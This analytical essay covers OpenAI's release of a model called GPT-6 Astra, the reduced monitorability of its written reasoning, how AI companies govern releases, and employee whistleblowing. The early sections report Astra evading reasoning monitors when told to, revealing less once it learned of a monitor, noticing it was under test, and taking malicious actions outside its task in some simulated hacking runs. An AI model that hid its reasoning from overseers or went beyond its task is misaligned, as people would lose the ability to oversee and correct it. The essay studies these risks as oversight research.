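OpenAI emphasised that most of the worrying results came from tests in which its staff told Astra to evade monitoring. In one test, though, simply telling Astra about the monitor made its reasoning less revealing. The company found no evidence that Astra could disguise complex reasoning as unrelated text, and inferred that the risk was mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. Mowshowitz objected that a harmful task may need written reasoning but none that looks suspicious, in which case the risk would extend to more tasks than OpenAI suggested.

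The cause is also disputed. OpenAI was "quite confident" that the design had not caused the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that it had not directly trained the reasoning to look good. It found that the increase correlated with the model's ability to solve problems without writing anything. Mowshowitz thought the jump was too large for general progress to explain. Based on Astra's overall ability, he would have expected a maths result of five to nine minutes instead of about 30. He also thought OpenAI's explanation would be worse news than a training mistake, because a company can reverse such a mistake more easily than it can stop models from becoming more capable.

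### What the 2025 position paper asked for

Pachocki had helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in July 2025, along with Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, all three of whom later criticised the reported change. Korbak and colleagues warned in the paper that written reasoning might not remain useful for monitoring, and named designs that reason internally as one threat. They asked developers to do three things.

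| Request in 2025 | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|
| Develop effective tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning | Ran several sets of tests and let the UK institute run others |
| Publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards | Published detailed results, including unfavourable ones |
| Use the results when deciding whether to train or release a model | Discussed them in its case for release, but gave no minimum standard |

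The paper did not set a minimum standard or recommend that companies ban any design. It said developers might consider whether to proceed with a new design whose reasoning they could not monitor, and explain the decision in the system card if they released the model. It added that they might prefer an earlier version of the model if monitoring became harder during training, or accept a small loss of visibility in return for a dramatic improvement in behaviour.

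OpenAI met the first two requests well. The third is harder to judge because the company did not say what result would have stopped the release. Its discussion of monitoring also did not describe recurrent depth or explain why OpenAI had used the technique. OpenAI could reply that the paper's example concerned designs that made monitoring impossible, whereas people could still read most of Astra's reasoning.

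Adler's "redline" was therefore stricter than anything the paper's authors had agreed to. The critics have a better argument from the paper's purpose, which was to make companies think carefully before giving up visibility. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the European Union's code of practice also turns the paper's request for reporting into a filing with the EU's AI Office. That could give regulators information that OpenAI does not publish.

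### Whether the benefits justified the release

The case for releasing Astra starts with its abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on a set of very hard maths problems and had helped solve long-standing open problems. Pachocki's strongest argument for training more capable models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI. Defenders do need good tools, but OpenAI could have given Astra only to vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, so a mistake in monitoring it could do unusually serious harm.

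How much of the lost visibility OpenAI could have avoided depends on its cause. If the loss came from general intelligence, any equally capable model would have had the same problem. If recurrent depth caused much of the loss, OpenAI could have kept more visibility by spending more on computing. Saving that money is a weaker justification than a scientific breakthrough, because customers could have paid higher prices or waited.

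OpenAI's main reason for accepting the loss was that Astra behaved better. An invented example shows how better behaviour could compensate for weaker monitoring:

| | Older model | Newer model, slightly harder to monitor | Newer model, much harder to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts at misbehaviour per million tasks | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Share the monitor catches | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Attempts it misses | 5 | 5 | 10 |

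In the middle column, the improvement in behaviour exactly cancels the loss of visibility. In the last column, the monitor misses twice as many attempts even though the newer model behaves better. Each missed attempt may also do more damage if the newer model is more capable. Micah Carroll of OpenAI similarly wrote after the release that the same amount of remaining misbehaviour becomes riskier as models become more capable.

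Another problem is that OpenAI partly measured Astra's behaviour by reading its reasoning. The company's count of 34 serious flags instead of 73 came from a monitor that used this reasoning to identify misbehaviour, so a model that revealed less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. This objection does not apply to the hacking test, where OpenAI could see whether Astra attacked the off-limits system.

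Outside testers gave further reasons for caution. Apollo Research found references to being in a test in Astra's reasoning in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were therefore not substantial evidence either way. In the UK institute's simulated hacking tests, Astra took malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off-limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more clearly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so these tests may overstate how often it would take such actions in a real one.

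OpenAI also added monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves software tools. This should catch many harmful actions, since destructive acts are often obvious without seeing the model's reasoning. It helps less against subtle failures, such as deliberately poor safety research. It also means OpenAI examines more of what customers' agents do.

OpenAI earns revenue from Astra and its customers get a better tool, but an agent may harm a company that does not use the model. Hugging Face had no say in the July test. In a September 9 letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman why OpenAI had released a model that was better at evading monitoring only weeks after that incident, and accused the company of appearing to put performance and profit first (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

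Blumenthal also objected that OpenAI had limited the outside investigation to one week of activity. Greenblatt's summary confirms that OpenAI defined the period. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Both statements can be true, since the investigators could publish their findings about that week without seeing everything before or after it.

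After the July break-in, OpenAI could not assume that keeping Astra private would protect outsiders, but a public release gives a model many more chances to go wrong. OpenAI hosts Astra, so it can still withdraw the model, though it cannot stop competitors from copying the approach.

### Whether to keep relying on written reasoning

OpenAI staff disagreed about how much effort to put into preserving this kind of monitoring. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October for reasons they dispute, called it a core part of the company's safety strategy with "no good substitute now". Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI employee, thought the effort to preserve it had been worthwhile but called it "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety". He expected it to fail eventually and wanted researchers to develop other ways of understanding models.

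Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a method's eventual failure was no reason to break it early, especially without a replacement. Shavit has the better argument about what to do now, but Achiam's warning still matters because a company that trusts the written reasoning too much may not notice when it stops being informative.

The most likely replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning is a monitor that examines its internal calculations. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that, within a year, this second kind would outperform the first. Greenblatt doubted that it would become good enough so soon, and said it might perform better only because written reasoning had lost almost all its value. Pachocki hopes to combine both methods.

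Several people wanted companies to agree on a shared standard. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to organise one with precise technical rules, and Jasmine Wang of OpenAI called for a commitment by several companies. As with a pause in training, a company that gave up a cheaper design on its own could fall behind its rivals, so someone would have to check that every company kept the agreement.

OpenAI promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it did not define that limit in the system card. Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved monitoring and alignment well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". He called for slowdowns and mandatory safety standards. By November, other employees were raising similar concerns about stronger, unreleased models.

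Developers may be able to restore some of a model's lost monitorability. In October, *Monitorability Is Trainable* reported that training models to make their reasoning more informative had worked in several settings, including on models that had become harder to monitor. Researchers do not yet know whether the improvement lasts through further training or holds up when a model tries to evade the monitor.

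## Who has the power to decide

Many people at OpenAI had an opinion about releasing Astra, but only a few could have stopped it. Someone who disagrees with a release may have any of four powers over it, or none:

- The right to advise lets a person see the evidence and make a recommendation, which the decision-maker can reject.
- The right to block lets a person stop or delay a release until the company meets some condition.
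- The right to overrule lets a person replace someone else's decision with a different one.
- The right to dismiss lets a person remove whoever makes the decisions.

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Monday, but its safety committee wants another month of tests. The chief executive can go ahead if the committee can only advise, but not if it can block the launch. A board that can overrule the chief executive can cancel the launch, or withdraw the model later if the company hosts it. If the model is released openly, the board has to act before the release, because the company can't recall copies that others have downloaded. A board that can only dismiss the chief executive has to decide whether stopping one launch justifies doing so.

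People can use these powers only if they know what is happening. A committee cannot block a launch that nobody has told it about.

### OpenAI's advisers, executives and directors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains most of the company's rules for releasing dangerous models. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews each model the framework covers and recommends what to do.

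The group can only advise. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leaders can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". They appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who settles any disagreement within it.

One advantage of this arrangement is that a single person is responsible for the result. Specialists whose only job is to prevent disasters might also delay a useful model too long, because they would be blamed for an accident but get little credit for a success. The drawback is that a member who often objects needs the chief executive's approval to stay in the group.

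Good advice also depends on the staff who run the tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

Directors have stronger powers. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the business, OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2025) stated before the restructuring that this committee could delay a release until the company resolved safety concerns.

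The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured further commitments in return for allowing OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), an assessment by two advocacy groups that consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, explains that the committee can require safety measures and halt releases. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

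The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had held up other models by requesting more information, and had met no pushback. Kolter belongs to the committee, but he was under oath and gave a specific number. Without knowing which models were delayed or for how long, outsiders can't tell whether the committee forced a real change or waited a few days for a missing test.

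Not For Private Gain raises doubts about the committee's independence. Its members are part-time directors, and the groups found no public evidence that they had their own staff to help oversee the company. As of early September, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so these directors had to both protect the charity's mission and run a business.

The agreements gave the OpenAI Foundation until late October to have a second director who served only the Foundation. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano also advises the US government on AI, and in that job he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. His appointment gives the committee more technical knowledge,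 although two independent directors are still a small minority.

The chief executive also has considerable power over the rules. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, but as with its other recommendations, the chief executive decides unless the board steps in. The framework allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

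The law limits this freedom somewhat. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, covers smaller-scale harm, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI must show material changes to the Foundation's safety committee and publish them within 30 days. Not For Private Gain says the company can face penalties in California for breaking this framework, but calls it a weaker version of the *Preparedness Framework*, partly because it mostly covers models OpenAI has released to outsiders. OpenAI describes it as a legal baseline and says it will keep using both frameworks.

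### How Astra went through the process

The table follows GPT-6 Astra through the steps in the *Preparedness Framework* and marks where someone who objected could have stopped it.

| Step | What happened with Astra in 2026 | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Staff test the model and write a report on its capabilities | By August 7 OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability | Nobody; the testers report what they find |
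| The advisory group judges whether the model has reached a danger threshold | On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra was "Critical" | Nobody; the group can ask for more tests, but leaders can go ahead without it |
| Staff write a report on the safeguards | OpenAI had added refusal training, filters and monitoring | Nobody; staff can report that the safeguards are weak |
| The advisory group recommends release, more tests or stronger safeguards | OpenAI did not describe the recommendation in its launch announcements | Nobody; the recommendation is only advice |
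| The chief executive or a designee decides | OpenAI released Astra on September 3 | The chief executive or designee |
| The board and its safety committee review the decision | OpenAI did not describe their role in those announcements | The committee can delay or halt the release, and the board can reverse the decision |

The table lists the directors last, but the committee can step in earlier. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, or report a suspected breach of the framework, but neither right lets them stop the launch. On-call staff can, however, pause a training run after a serious alert.

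*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company had reached its first finding the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. Further tests strengthened the evidence. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the host computer. On 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra wrote working attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also used two previously unknown flaws.

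Judging the safeguards required more discretion. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters and monitoring might catch many of the other 8.5%. OpenAI concluded that the protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but the framework sets no minimum refusal rate, so a member of the advisory group who thought 91.5% was too low could not have cited a rule that Astra had broken.

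The framework contained one apparently strict rule. If a model reached "Critical", OpenAI was supposed to stop developing it until the company had specified safeguards strong enough for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but had not done so by early September.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models the company planned to release, partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls and restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before it announced the "Critical" rating.

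Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it should already have had a standard for them. OpenAI could reply that the framework required it to specify safeguards but didn't say where to publish them, and that it had strengthened its protections before restarting the run. The framework's wording is loose enough to support that reply, but the rule does much less to limit the company's leaders if they can also decide when they have met it.

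OpenAI has since added an earlier check. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), models like Astra must pass an alignment test before staff can use them internally. A failed test can therefore hold up a model without anyone having to argue for a delay, although someone still has to choose the passing score.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

AI companies' safety frameworks are similar partly because the companies borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledged that its capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. The companies differ more in who can use such reports to stop a release.

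Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. The officer's duties include approving releases, which in effect gives the officer the right to block them. The two must share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead with a model that needs stronger safeguards. The board must also approve changes to the policy, so Anthropic's chief executive has less freedom to rewrite the rules than OpenAI's.

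The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Its trustees are not allowed to hold company stock directly, so a delayed release would not cost them money as it might an investor. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a single share, held through a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, would carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the Trust elects. No public conflict at Anthropic has tested the Trust's power against the founders'.

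Google DeepMind relies more on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework lists councils that could approve its response to a dangerous capability: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. An appropriate company body has to accept the argument that a model with such a capability is safe before its general release. The reviewers can therefore block a release, but the framework does not specify which executives could overrule them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has its own board, and Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

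Under Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, the company will not release a model it rates "high" risk unless it can reduce the risk, and it will stop developing one it rates "critical". Experts inside and outside Meta contribute to the assessment, and senior managers review it.

Those managers work for Zuckerberg, whom shareholders can't remove without his consent. His shares carry ten votes each, while most others carry one, so he has about 60% of the votes with about 13% of the shares. Other people at Meta can't outvote him, but they can try to persuade him, resign or appeal to regulators.

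| | Advise | Block | Overrule | Dismiss the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The Foundation's safety committee | Board | OpenAI Group's board, whose directors the Foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | Staff and outside experts | Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Board, with a majority elected by the Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Safety staff and councils | The council reviewing the model | Google's leaders and Alphabet's board | Google's leaders and Alphabet's board |
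| Meta | Staff and outside experts | Senior managers | Zuckerberg | Nobody without Zuckerberg's consent |

Some entries for Google and Meta are inferences from how corporate authority ordinarily works, because their frameworks do not describe what happens when reviewers and executives disagree. OpenAI has published the most detail about how such disagreements are handled, but it has also had the most public conflicts, which show how differently the rules can work in practice.

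### The deployment safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review important models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which could dismiss Altman.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described the test to *The New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had run a small test with an early version without the review. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India deployment among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in 2023.

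Microsoft ran the test, so it is weak evidence that Altman deliberately evaded a review. The directors complained about what he told them afterwards. According to a March 2025 article by Keach Hagey in *The Wall Street Journal*, an employee told a director about the breach just after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The safety board could refuse approval, but in practice Microsoft had a copy of the model and could run it on its own servers without waiting for an answer.

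The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster model that OpenAI announced in November 2023, involved Altman more directly. Tasha McCauley, then a director, testified that he had wrongly cited the legal department as saying the model did not need the safety board's review. Hagey reported that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not support Altman's account. Some coverage of the trial places this dispute in India, but seems to combine two events about a year apart.

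Musk's lawyers made the broader accusation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none, Piedmont Exedra reported. Their hired expert David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is useful on what directors should do, but it adds no evidence against Altman because he was assuming that the lawyers would prove their account.

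The claim that Altman misdescribed the legal advice is better supported than the claim that nobody reviewed the model, because Murati could compare what Altman told her with what the lawyer said. But Altman could have misunderstood the lawyer, and the model could still have gone through other tests. Under the current framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether an ambiguous case needs review, so staff can ask somebody other than the chief executive.

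### How directors learned about ChatGPT

Helen Toner, another former director, said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after Altman's return, replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. This reasonably explains why staff might not have thought the launch needed the board's approval, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that the board did not know.

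Under today's rules, directors might still not hear about a launch like ChatGPT's. The *Preparedness Framework* covers significant new features only if the result could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. A chat window for an older model would probably not qualify. Yet ChatGPT changed OpenAI's business and competitors' plans more than many technically stronger models have. To have a say in such launches, a board needs to be told about important products as well as dangerous ones.

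### The removal and return of Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. The four were Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats. The charity's board controlled the business and could legally replace its chief executive. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the business but had no vote on the board.

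Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that former directors later testified they had acted against Altman because of a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Sutskever said he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She had joined the board believing that its structure could resist pressure from investors, but that structure worked only if executives kept the directors informed.

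McCauley also said that Altman had falsely told another director that she wanted Toner removed from the board. Toner had published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. If McCauley's account is accurate, Altman was trying to change the membership of the board, which had the power to dismiss him.

The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not control what employees and investors did next. Brockman resigned, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and saying "There's been an evil coup".

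Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever and Brockman also lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed and Taylor became chair.

The directors dismissed Altman lawfully but could not sustain the decision. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the charity would have kept the company's name, contracts and existing models, but the people who knew how to build the next ones would have worked outside its control. A director who had voted for the dismissal on safety grounds could reasonably conclude that this would make matters worse. By threatening to leave, employees had gained something close to a right to overrule the board, though no document gave it to them.

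Their letter is weaker evidence that they thought the directors were wrong about Altman. The board had explained very little, so employees had to judge the decision without most of the evidence. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was planning a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Others may have trusted Altman more than directors they rarely met.

OpenAI's new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. According to a summary the company published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That is compatible with much of the former directors' testimony, since they might have had no objection to GPT-4 Turbo itself and still have worried about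 whether Altman described its review accurately.

A narrower decision might have lasted. The directors could have delayed GPT-4 Turbo until the safety board reviewed it, or required Altman to report every exception to the review process. Employees would have had much less reason to resign over a delay of a few weeks. But the directors' main complaint was that they could not rely on Altman's reports, and a new reporting rule would still have depended on them.

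Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for very advanced AI, testified that the replacement directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The later appointments of Kolter and Christiano partly answer that criticism. The power to halt releases gives directors a more practical option than dismissing the chief executive. To use that power well, they need to hear about problems in time. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain noted that the public did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

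### Altman's answers and the end of the trial

Altman gave jurors his account of the board crisis on May 12, 2026. He said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board", and that he felt bad about the misunderstandings. He acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" and a large difference of opinion, KTVU reported. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo raised Sutskever's accusation of a pattern of lying, Altman disagreed with Molo's description. He also said he was not aware that McCauley had accused him, in those words, of creating a "toxic culture of lying".

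In *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, Ruwitch (2026) reports that Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so." Asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. These answers do not establish what he told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo.

Altman also testified that if OpenAI decided not to sell some of its most advanced technology for safety reasons, Microsoft could not sell it either. That would give OpenAI more control than it had during the test in India, if Microsoft kept to the agreement.

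Other witnesses disagreed about the company's priorities. Kolter said that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people worked on safety there. He joined the board in August 2024, so his experience does not cover the events that led to Altman's dismissal. Campbell said the company had become more focused on products during her years there, and that it dissolved her team in 2024.

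Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo OpenAI's restructuring and make the defendants give up as much as $150 billion to the charity. On May 18 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that he had filed his claims too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims the same day. Musk said he would appeal.

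Because the case ended on the question of timing, neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman had misled his directors. He remained chief executive and kept his seats on the boards of the company and the charity that controls it.

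## What employees can do when they disagree

Few people at an AI company can block a release, and the company has no duty to consult most of the others. An employee who objects still has several options, which differ in who hears the objection and what the employee risks by raising it.

| Option | Who hears the objection | What the employee risks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Managers and colleagues | Usually little |
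| Formal complaint | The board, the lawyers or a reporting channel | A worse relationship with managers, if they learn who complained |
| Open letter | The public | Some loss of trust, though less when hundreds of others sign |
| Contact with outside evaluators or regulators | People who can investigate | Dismissal or a lawsuit, if the company considers the information confidential |
| Resignation | Anyone who will listen | Salary, future shares and any influence from inside |

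The order is only a rough guide. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling very advanced AI at OpenAI, says the company dismissed him in 2024 because he complained to the board. According to the summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo criticising the company's defences against spies and sent it to the directors after a serious security incident. The human resources department gave him an official warning. He says that when OpenAI later dismissed him, someone told him the memo was why he was being dismissed rather than warned again.

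OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information in a planning document he shared with outside researchers. He says that he had removed the confidential parts and that sharing such documents was normal at the company. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

Former employees have less to lose by approaching regulators than current ones. In 2025 a group of them joined outside experts in a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's restructuring, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported. The attorneys general allowed the restructuring only after obtaining binding commitments on safety oversight from the company. They had a legal duty to examine the plan anyway, so the letter may have had only a small effect.

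### Why researchers have leverage, and what limits it

A company can replace most employees who leave in protest. The few researchers who know how to improve the most advanced models are much harder to replace, and competitors have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep them. Companies also let these researchers criticise rivals and discuss the dangers of AI on social media, which few other large employers would tolerate.

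This leverage depends on how much competitors want to hire an employee, which has little to do with how much that employee knows about a particular danger. A reviewer who reads violent conversations may understand the risk better than a sought-after researcher and still be easy to replace.

Equity (shares or similar rights in the company) gives employees a reason to stay and keep quiet. It usually vests, or becomes theirs, in stages. Suppose a company promises a researcher $4 million in shares over four years, with the first $1 million vesting after twelve months. She gets nothing if she resigns after ten months, but can leave with $1 million two months later. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him shortly before his first shares, worth almost $1 million, would have vested. He says the company offered him the shares if he signed its exit papers, but he refused.

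Confidentiality agreements continue to apply after someone leaves. A former employee can usually say that a company is reckless, but may not be free to describe the test result or the meeting that convinced them, in which case outsiders cannot check the warning.

### The 2024 dispute over exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. His exit papers included a non-disparagement clause that would have stopped him from criticising the company. He said the papers and his messages with OpenAI made clear that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he did not sign. The possible loss of shares he had already earned put far more pressure on him to sign than the ordinary loss of future shares would have. He refused, and OpenAI accepted his decision.

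After the terms became public in May, OpenAI promised to change them. It told current and former staff that it would not cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and said it had never done so. US senators later asked whether the company could exclude people from the private sales where employees sell their shares. OpenAI repeated its statement about cancellation but did not answer the question.

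On June 4 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, where one of them, Neel Nanda, still did. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away vested equity as a punishment for it.
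2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for accusing OpenAI of recklessness while offering few details. That is a fair complaint about the evidence, but the confidentiality agreements the signers objected to help explain the lack of details.

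The fourth request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI supported some kind of whistleblower protection but thought this version would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they personally judged it right. He warned that some disclosures could be dangerous in themselves, and feared that the letter would damage an unwritten agreement that staff could voice worries about AI in public as long as they kept company secrets. The signers had accepted that employees should first raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, if an adequate process existed. But under the proposal, the employee would often be the one to judge whether that process had failed.

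### What whistleblower law protects

California and the European Union have since put parts of the letter into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

| | California's act | EU directive, as applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers generally, including contractors, job applicants and former staff |
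| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of the AI Act |
| Who can receive the report | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate | An internal channel or a public authority |
| Whether they can go public | The act gives no protection for this | Yes, in limited circumstances |

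California's act protects employees who report a danger they have reasonable cause to believe exists, even if nothing illegal is involved. The danger must be extreme, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their directors at least once a quarter. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

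This act may not cover an engineer who works on products. California's older and broader whistleblower law covers other employees if they reasonably believe the company is breaking a law or regulation.

Under the EU directive, someone can go public if they report to the authorities and get no adequate response, normally within three months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public or that the authorities would not act. These rules are close to the fourth request in the 2024 letter. The directive applies through each country's national law, and it is uncertain how much it would help a researcher working in San Francisco.

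Neither law gives employees a general right to share secrets with journalists or private evaluators, though many safety staff now work with private evaluators every week.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, had about a hundred times as many signers as the 2024 letter. The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. They argued that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

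The employees did not call for an immediate slowdown in their open letter, which made it easier for people with different views to sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes one OpenAI employee who opposed stopping AI development and another, Micah Carroll, who thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, thought the wording played down the danger because "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity.

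Fortune (2026) reported that the letter's signers included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was therefore partly a request by the companies' leaders, so signing it is weak evidence of disagreement with management.

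Mowshowitz also reproduced a count from the first day, which compared signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The figures are approximate, and many employees may not have seen the letter by then. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than the table suggests. A copy of the list from the same day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Almost a quarter withheld their names even though their chief executives supported the request, but some may have been more worried about strangers online than about their employers.

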